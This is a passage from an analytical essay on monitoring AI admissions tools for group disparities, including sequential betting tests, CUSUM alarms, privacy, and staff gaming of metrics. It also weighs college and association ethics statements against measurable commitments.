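If the tool selects both groups at the same rate, the average multiplier is exactly 1. A mathematical result called Ville's inequality then limits the chance that the stake will ever reach 20 to one in 20, however long the game lasts. The monitor therefore raises an alarm when the stake reaches 20. Staff can check the stake after every applicant, stop early or carry on into the next year, and the risk of a false alarm stays at or below 5%.

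*Monitoring of Static Fairness* (Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues, 2025) draws the same distinction for monitors that report an estimate with a margin of error. Some margins hold at all moments simultaneously, while weaker ones hold only for a single moment. A college that wants to act whenever the figures look bad needs the first kind.

If the tool selects 30% of group A and 20% of group B, the sceptic wins 24% of rounds, loses 14% and breaks even in the rest. The stake tends to grow by about 1.3% a round and reaches 20 after roughly 230 rounds on average. At 50 applicants from each group a day, that is about five days. The example makes the method look a little better than it is, because a bet of 0.25 happens to suit a gap of this size. Chugg and colleagues instead start with a bet of zero and adjust it according to past results, which also lets the sceptic switch sides if the tool favours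 group B.

Detecting some gap is much easier than showing that it is large. The college can build a tolerance into the bet by subtracting it from *A* − *B*. If it tolerates a gap of up to five percentage points, the same ten-point gap takes about four times as many applicants to detect. A similar change tests the four-fifths rule directly:

new stake = old stake × [1 + *λ*(0.8*A* − *B*)]

With *λ* between 0 and 1, this game is fair or unfavourable to the sceptic whenever group B's selection rate is at least 0.8 times group A's. If the true rates are 30% for group A and 20% for group B, the ratio is 0.67, but it would take about 1,100 applicants from each group to establish that it is below 0.8. This is a good reason to have an early alarm that starts an investigation and a later one that can trigger a pause.

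Chugg and colleagues compared their betting method with ordinary tests repeated on batches of credit, census and insurance data. The ordinary tests produced far too many false alarms without a correction, and with a strict one they were usually slower than betting to detect unfair models. Betting also detected the unfairness when the researchers replaced a fair model with an unfair one after 400 steps.

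An alarm can still take longer if the tool starts to favour one group only after a long run of even results. Suppose the sceptic keeps betting 0.25 through 200 rounds in which the tool selects 25% of both groups. The stake typically shrinks to about 0.09, so when the tool starts to favour group A by ten percentage points, the alarm takes around 400 rounds instead of 230. The adaptive rule reduces this loss by betting little while the results are even. The college could also restart the game whenever the model changes, but each restart adds another 5% risk of a false alarm unless the college raises the threshold.

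A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, detects late changes more directly. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm (2026)* uses one that adds up the amount by which each gap exceeds 0.11 and raises an alarm when the total passes 0.1. If the gaps in four successive weeks are 0.12, 0.14, 0.15 and 0.15, the running total is 0.01, 0.04, 0.08 and then 0.12, so the alarm comes in the fourth week. The study tested this only on simulated drift. In *Towards Fair ML*, Kruyt (2023) compared several such methods on 13 kinds of artificial bias. CUSUM and two sequential tests worked best, and Kruyt recommended using them together. That seems sensible, provided the college allows for the extra false alarms from running more than one.

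An alarm from any of these methods covers only the first step of the legal test, the disparity.

### Small groups, late outcomes and batches

Continuous monitoring cannot detect a gap until enough people from the affected group have applied. If 40 people from a small minority apply each year, a monitor that needs 230 of them to detect a ten-point gap would take almost six years. Even with 15,540 applicants, Lee and colleagues had too few Native American and Pacific Islander applicants to find significant changes in how consistently the models ranked them. Davis and colleagues could make racial comparisons only between Black and white patients, because dividing 1.7 million operations into quarters left too few operations on patients from other groups. A yearly audit has the same weakness, and it is often worse if the audit starts from nothing each time, whereas the betting test can carry its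 stake from one season to the next.

A university can check many groups at once, though detecting a disparity then takes longer. To keep the total risk of a false alarm at 5%, Chugg and colleagues multiply the threshold by the number of games. A university that ran five comparisons at each of five stages would have 25 games, so its threshold would rise from 20 to 500. Because the stake grows by multiplication, reaching 500 takes only about twice as long as reaching 20.

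Continuous monitoring cannot answer some questions during the admissions season because the outcomes are not yet known. Baumeister and colleagues tested FairMon on a tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, where each prediction could be checked only after two years. A university that wants to compare graduation rates may wait six. By then it has probably replaced the model, so the result is more useful for designing the next model than for correcting the old one. A yearly audit has the same delay. A university can monitor selection rates, scores and overrides without waiting, but those figures cannot show whether the tool chose the right people.

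Making decisions in batches limits monitoring more than it limits audits. If a college releases all its offers on one day, it can check them only once, and an ordinary statistical test would work just as well. Rankings have the same problem, because the top fifth isn't known until the model has ranked everyone. The college can get an earlier warning by monitoring essay scores. The betting formula works with any value between 0 and 1, so the college can enter a score of 9 on a 12-point scale as 0.75. When several applicants from one group arrive before any from the other, Chugg and colleagues use those applicants' average score.

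The order of the data can also affect the results. People who apply in October may differ from those who apply in January, and a college that fills its places as it goes will become stricter. Comparing applicants who applied at about the same time removes some of this effect. If the college processes different groups of applicants in different weeks, the monitor may report a difference caused by the timetable.

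### Privacy and the cost of keeping watch

A display that updates after every decision can reveal private information about individual applicants. Suppose it shows that the college has admitted 12 of 40 disabled applicants, and five minutes later it shows 13 of 41. Anyone who knows whose application staff decided on in those five minutes can tell that the applicant is disabled. Rounding the totals would help, as would publishing them only after at least ten new decisions in each group. A yearly audit must also hide very small groups, but it gives readers far fewer chances to subtract one total from another. Baumeister and colleagues leave formal privacy protection for future work.

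The calculations cost little. Most of the expense is in linking the records, keeping them accurate and investigating alarms. Pocock observed that the organisers of cancer trials were usually too busy to watch their data constantly and often did not get results promptly. He therefore recommended checks at regular intervals, and a small admissions office would probably do best with a weekly check. Yearly audits also need linked data and someone to investigate, but the work is concentrated in a shorter period and a temporary team can do it. For a scholarship with 50 applicants, it makes more sense to audit several years of pooled data than to check weekly.

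### When staff adjust to the measure

A monitored figure can improve without anyone receiving fairer treatment. Harvard's admission rates show how this could happen, whatever the university intended. *Recruit to reject?* (Arcidiacono, Kinsler and Ransom, 2022) reports that the African American share of Harvard's applicants grew by almost 57% in four years, while their share of admissions changed little. The growth came from applicants with lower SAT scores. Overall admission rates for different races moved much closer together, but the large racial differences in admission rates among high-scoring applicants did not change. The Harvard Crimson (2019) reported that the admission rate for African American applicants fell from 16.7% to 7.8% over the study period.

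Whether Harvard did this on purpose is disputed. The Journal of Blacks in Higher Education's *Study Charges Harvard With Recruiting Black Applicants Who Have No Chance* (2019) quotes the researchers' finding that the university greatly expanded its recruitment of low-scoring African American applicants, which would mask racial preferences. Natasha Kumar Warikoo, a Harvard education professor, told The Harvard Crimson that she did not think admissions officers were intentionally recruiting students with no chance of admission. Wider recruitment can have honest motives, and the figures would look the same whatever the motive.

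A college could hide a gap in admission rates by recruiting applicants it then rejects. For example, suppose it has 500 strong applicants from each of two groups and admits 40% of group A and 60% of group B. If it persuades 250 more people from group B to apply and rejects them all, both groups have an admission rate of 40% and the impact ratio is 1. Among the strong applicants, the ratio is still 0.67. A monitor should therefore track the number of applicants and compare people with similar scores as well as whole groups. A college could also move a gap from one stage to another, for example by equalising offers and cutting scholarships, which is another reason to measure every stage.

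Yearly audits are open to the same tricks, and everyone knows when they are coming. Continuous monitoring adds another risk, that staff who can see the running totals may change their decisions to influence them. Pocock warned that showing doctors a trial's interim results could affect their behavior, and advised some secrecy. If a reader sees that a racial group is behind and admits a few more of its members to correct the figure, that is also disparate treatment. Readers should not see the totals, and the official who receives an alarm should have the tool examined and repaired instead of asking for different decisions.

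## Whether monitoring can replace ethics statements

Ethics statements usually mix claims about what a college does, such as treating applicants fairly, with decisions about what it ought to do, such as which tasks to leave to people. A college that monitored its tools closely could replace most of the claims with published measurements. It would still have to make the decisions itself, although the measurements would often reveal the drawbacks of a decision.

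### What colleges and their associations promise

The National Association for College Admission Counseling (NACAC) represents admissions officers and school counsellors. Its *Guide to Ethical Practice in College Admission* (2025) encourages members to keep any use of AI in line with "transparency, integrity, fairness, and respect for student dignity". Showing that a college had broken this clause would be hard, because the guide does not explain what fairness or dignity requires of an AI essay scorer. NACAC also recommends that colleges publish the factors they consider in admission, aid and scholarship decisions. This is easier to check, since a college that used an essay score without listing it would arguably be in breach.

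NACAC could do little about a breach of its new AI clause, because the clause is only advice. Members once had to follow the association's ethics code to keep their membership. In 2017 the Justice Department identified parts of the code as anti-competitive, and in 2020 the association's assembly replaced the code with recommendations.

Universities often promise that people will review applications. Gecker reported that after complaints about its essay scoring, the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill updated its website, which says that "extensively trained human application evaluators" assess every application. ABC11's *AI is new tool for some universities and colleges* reports that North Carolina State University uses AI to summarise key data, and a person then reads the essay and reviews the whole application. An auditor could use a log of who opened each file to find applications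 that nobody read, but not to establish whether the rest were evaluated well.

The University of Southern California makes a simpler promise in *Humanizing the Admission Process*, an admissions blog post that calls the university's review "entirely human" and rules out using AI even to calculate grade averages. Purchasing records or software logs could disprove that. But people can discriminate too, and the promise does not commit USC to comparing its readers' decisions across groups. Other pages on AI are for applicants, such as Northwestern University's *Artificial Intelligence and Admission* (2025), whose guidance on using AI in an application commits applicants but not the admissions office.

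The University of Washington Graduate School's rules are much easier to check. Its *Guidance on the Use of AI for Graduate Admissions Committees* (2026) includes a policy that bars AI from ranking, selecting or eliminating candidates and from judging their potential. Programmes must disclose their use of AI on the application page, and admissions committees must review that use for possible bias every year. The school also tells committees to log their tools and prompts, and to check whether some groups get more administrative warnings than others.

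That last check matters even though the AI doesn't rank applicants. Suppose the software marks 60 of 300 international applications as incomplete, compared with 50 of 500 domestic ones. International applicants are then twice as likely to get a warning, perhaps because the software misreads foreign transcripts. A false warning could delay a good application. The rule's weakness is that the committee using the software also reviews it.

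### The medical colleges' yearly audit

In July 2024 the Association of American Medical Colleges, or AAMC, published principles for using AI to select medical students and trainee doctors. AAMC's *Principles for Responsible AI in Medical School and Residency Selection* (2025) goes well beyond a declaration of values. It recommends that institutions:

- pilot a tool where little or nothing is at stake, and check that it works as intended for different groups
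- keep the process the same throughout an application cycle and record any changes
- audit the system and its output for bias every year
- review the system after each cycle and decide whether to adjust it
- set standards for detecting drift

These recommendations require measurement, but the AAMC does not specify which groups to compare, how large a gap matters or whether to publish the results. One medical school could compare admission rates by race, another could check only how accurate its model is for men and women, and both could say they had done the yearly audit.

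Stopping a tool as soon as a monitor detects a problem may also conflict with keeping the process the same for all applicants. Suppose a school discovers in November that its screening model undervalues applicants from one group. If it stops using the model, October's applicants will have faced a different process from December's, but if it continues, it will knowingly treat more people unfairly. The best solution is probably to stop and have people reread the applications that the model has already ranked low, so that everyone gets the corrected process. This works only if the school has not yet filled its interview places.

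A second conflict concerns privacy. The AAMC recommends letting applicants ask schools to delete their data, but an auditor needs records of the people a school rejected. If a school admits 40 of 200 applicants from a group, the selection rate is 20%. If it then deletes the records of 40 rejected applicants at their request, the rate calculated from the remaining records is 25%. The school can avoid this error by saving the group totals before deleting individual records.

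### Staff who know about bias but cannot act on it

Both audits and human oversight depend on people who can recognise bias and act on it. In February 2025 the testing organisation ETS surveyed members of NAGAP, an association for graduate admissions staff. *The Algorithm at the Gate* (Gooch and Haviland, 2026) reports that of the 125 people who answered a question about AI bias, 113 (90.4%) had at least some idea of the concept, but only 29 (23.2%) felt confident enough to use their understanding in actions and decisions.

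The survey is a rough guide. Only 206 of NAGAP's 1,207 members answered any part of the questionnaire, and people who feel confident may not be competent. Staff may also have learned a lot since early 2025. Still, a promise of human oversight offers little protection if most of the people doing it would not know how to respond to a biased score. Monitoring needs fewer experts, because software makes the comparisons and a few trained officials can investigate the alarms for a whole university.

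The respondents also expected AI to be more useful to colleges than to applicants. About 73% agreed that it would make candidates easier to evaluate within two to four years, and 71% disagreed that it would make admissions fairer.

Nobody has a good national picture of how colleges check their tools. On 7 September 2026 the House Committee on Education and Workforce asked the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes and spending for Congress, to find out how colleges monitor their tools to make sure the output is accurate and treats applicants impartially. The committee also asked how widely colleges use AI to choose students and scholarship winners, and how they deal with applicants who use AI. Tim Walberg, the committee's chairman, wrote that some colleges say AI only supplements human review, while other reports suggest that some use it, or are considering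 using it, for final decisions.

The answers should help show whether colleges keep such promises. But the letter does not request a comparison of results between groups, so the office could describe every college's monitoring without finding out whether any tool discriminates. Concern has continued. In November, *With little oversight, colleges are using AI to handle admissions work* (Carapezza, 2026) reported worries about privacy, transparency and equity.

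### The case that principles change little

Some critics would give up ethics statements altogether. Munn (2022), in *The uselessness of AI ethics*, calls AI principles "meaningless" because an organisation can define a word like "fairness" to suit what it already does, "isolated" because developers train and work in places that largely ignore ethics, and "toothless" because breaking them has no consequences. Munn also considers them a dangerous distraction, since writing them uses money and expertise that could go to more effective work.

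Munn cites an experiment in which telling students and professional software developers to consider their field's code of ethics made no discernible difference to their decisions. Munn also cites interviews at five companies developing AI, in which everyone said ethics was important but that their development practices did not take it into account. The criticism continues. *The Sense and Nonsense of AI Ethics* (O'Hara, January 2026) described the field as a "growing cottage industry".

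Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, makes a more moderate case by comparing AI with medicine. Medical principles influence what doctors do because the profession has four things that AI development lacks:

- a common aim, the patient's health, and a legal duty to serve the patient's interests
- a long professional history that has produced detailed standards of good conduct
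- proven ways to turn principles into practice, such as ethics committees and licensing
- strong legal and professional accountability

Admissions falls somewhere between the two. NACAC describes students' best interests as its members' primary ethical concern, so the profession has a stated common aim. But colleges also need tuition revenue, and software that offers a student the smallest scholarship they will accept does not serve that student's interests. When NACAC made its code voluntary, admissions also lost some of the accountability that Mittelstadt considers essential.

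Defenders of principles can answer that only bad statements are vague. For example, someone with no training in ethics could tell whether a committee at the University of Washington had let AI rank its candidates. A statement can also require each college to choose and publish a measure of fairness, even if colleges disagree about which is best. Munn's own alternatives include auditing and measurable goals, which the AAMC's principles already recommend.

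This is a good answer to the charge that the principles are meaningless, but it does not make them enforceable. The AAMC's recommendations are voluntary, and there is little evidence yet that rules like Washington's improve decisions, though such rules at least make it possible to check whether anyone follows them.

### The case for building checks into the work

Supporters of continuous auditing want testing to be a routine part of making and using an algorithm. In *Creating Auditing Tools for AI Equity*, Jackson and Mustafa (2023) complain that engineers often use fairness tools at the end of development, as "a last box to check". They propose that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology supply tools for testing a system at every stage of development. Developers would run the tests and could sign the results digitally, so that an investigator could later verify who had approved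 each stage and whether anyone had altered the code.

Jackson and Mustafa present this as an alternative to blind trust and to constant government monitoring, which they consider unrealistic because new systems appear every day. A university has far fewer systems to watch, so it could test each one before use and then monitor its results during the season.

Two past cases in admissions and student finance support making these checks routine. GRADE's developers in Texas had the data to compare groups but seem not to have done so, and the Dutch student-finance agency went more than ten years without a comparison. If using either system for another year had required a signed comparison, the check would have been much harder to forget.

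The main objection is that developers would be testing their own work. A signature doesn't prove that the approved test was suitable. A vendor might honestly certify an essay scorer without knowing that a college planned to use it only for borderline applicants, or that staff would overrule it more often for one group. The college therefore has to test its own results, and someone independent should repeat a sample of the tests.

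### Who chooses what to measure

Even an excellent monitor cannot decide what it should look for. Mittelstadt argues that every step from a principle to a practical requirement involves a new value judgement, and that agreement on the principle does not justify the later steps. A college that starts with "fairness" has to make at least these choices:

1. Which groups should it compare? Race and sex are obvious, but it could also include disability, family income or being the first in the family to attend college.
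2. What should be equal: selection rates, error rates or scores for similar applicants?
3. How large a gap should it accept, and how strong must the evidence be?
4. What loss of accuracy or revenue would it accept to reduce the gap?

Two colleges could agree that admissions should be fair and disagree about what fairness requires. Equal selection rates usually conflict with equal error rates, so someone would still have to choose which to correct even if a monitor reported both.

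Whoever has the data often chooses what kind of discrimination to look for. Federal officials are searching universities' records for racial preferences, but a different administration could search the same records for rules that put Black or Hispanic applicants at an unjustified disadvantage.

This argument is sound, but it doesn't justify measuring less. A college that refuses to choose a measure still uses a tool with particular weights and a cut-off, and the results differ between groups. Measurement makes the difference public, so people can argue about whether it is acceptable. The law settles part of the question by naming protected characteristics, but it leaves plenty for the college to decide.

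### When monitoring becomes a formality

Munn warns that vague principles encourage ethical "box ticking", and audits can too. The firm that monitored the lender Upstart warned that some testing for fairer models could become "window-dressing". New York's hiring law produced audits that satisfied the rules but revealed almost nothing. A university's yearly review could become a short meeting that approves last year's report.

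A monitoring dashboard can fail by raising too many false alarms. If a college compares 12 pairs of groups at five stages every week, at the 5% level and without correcting for multiple comparisons, it will get about three false alarms a week even if the process has no disparities. After two months of these, staff may well ignore a real one. Even with a correction, the college would have to check that someone responds to the remaining alarms. It could test this by adding an artificial disparity to a copy of the data and recording how long the responsible official takes to investigate.

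Even a bad audit has an advantage over a vague ethics statement, because outsiders can expose its flaws. Researchers were able to discover that one New York audit used randomly generated scores because the employer had published the report. They could not have tested a sentence about valuing fairness this way. Outsiders can check a college's audits only if the college publishes its methods and the number of people in each group, not just a dashboard showing that it passed.

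### Turning one sentence into commitments

A typical ethics statement might contain the sentence "we use AI fairly and with human oversight". Virginia Tech's general promise to monitor its essay reader is only slightly more specific. A college could replace each part of the sentence with something that an outsider can check:

| Words | Measurable commitment | Evidence of a breach |
|---|---|---|
| We | A named official outside the admissions office is responsible for every tool, including those from vendors, and can pause it | The post is vacant, or the official needs permission to pause a tool |
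| use AI | The college lists each tool, its task and its version before applications open, and announces any change | Logs contain a tool or version that is not on the list |
| fairly | The college compares named groups at every stage, publishes the results yearly and investigates any impact ratio that is reliably below 0.9 | A comparison is missing, or nobody investigated a low ratio |
| fairly | Changing only the name on an application does not change its average score | A paired test finds a reliable difference |
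| with human oversight | A person reads every application, and readers catch at least 80% of planted AI errors | Files have no reader, or readers miss too many errors |

The 0.9 and 80% thresholds are examples, and the college would have to defend whichever figures it chose. American colleges would also need legal advice before publishing comparisons by race, since federal investigators might use them as evidence.

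Human oversight is the hardest part to measure. In a blog post, the Law School Admission Council (LSAC) calls it "essential" and wants professionals to scrutinise AI results. The obvious measure, how often people overrule the software, is ambiguous because a low rate could mean that the software makes few mistakes or that people miss many of them. If readers correct 3% of AI summaries, the software may make mistakes in 3% of cases and readers catch them all, or it may make mistakes in 15% and readers catch only a fifth.

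Planted errors can distinguish between these possibilities. The college could invent 100 applications, each with one clear mistake in its summary, and mix them in with the real ones. If readers caught 20 of the mistakes, the true detection rate would probably be between 12% and 28%, far below the 80% target. Because the applications are invented, a missed error does not harm anyone, provided the college removes them before it makes decisions.

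Measuring oversight would also show how much time it takes. An AI summary saves little time if a person still reads every document carefully, so a large time saving probably means that people are reading less of the application. A college should therefore tell applicants which parts a person may no longer read, because applicants can't learn this from the phrase "human oversight".

A college that published these commitments and its results every year could delete the original sentence without depriving applicants of any information.

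### What the measurements leave undecided

None of these commitments settles whether a college should use the tool at all. A lottery would give every group roughly the same selection rate, pass any paired test and cost almost nothing, but few colleges would choose their students that way. Some people object to automated judgement even when it is accurate and even-handed. Respondents to the ETS survey rated letting AI judge an applicant's overall quality, without further human evaluation, at 1.54 on a scale from 1 (clearly unethical) to 4 (clearly ethical). Data on errors and costs could persuade some of them, but not those who think respect requires a person to make the judgement.

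A monitor also cannot define merit. Suppose one applicant scores 90 for grades and 60 for community service, while another scores 80 for both. If grades count for 80% of the total, the first applicant wins by 84 to 80. If they count for 60%, the second wins by 80 to 78. Graduation records might show which formula better predicts who will finish a degree, but a college may also want future doctors for rural areas, or students who will help their classmates. The AAMC suggests using surveys and focus groups to identify the qualities a school is looking for. These can show what people want, but the school still has to decide whose wishes should count.

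The remaining question is what a college owes the people it rejects. Student Defense (2026), a legal advocacy group for students, recommends that colleges disclose how they use AI before students apply and make a person accountable for every decision. In September, the group reported that protections for students had not kept pace with colleges' use of AI (Sanchez, 2026). Disclosure lets people choose where to apply, but it does not help them get a mistake corrected afterwards.

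At North Carolina, some students learned about the computer's score by requesting their own admissions files under a federal privacy law that gives students access to their records. A newspaper story in the AI Incident Database describes one who found out in 2020 and another in 2024. The law does not cover applicants who never attended the university, so it gives rejected applicants, who have the most reason to question their scores, no right to see them.

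A North Carolina spokesperson said the university had "no legal obligation" to require or read essays, EdScoop reported. That may well be correct, but someone who spent weeks on an essay could reasonably expect a person to read it. A college could also let rejected applicants see their scores, correct factual errors and ask for a second reading. If 5,000 people asked and each reading took 20 minutes, that would be about 1,700 hours of work. Monitoring could then measure how often a second reading changed the result, and for which groups, but the college would first have to decide that the readings were worth the work.
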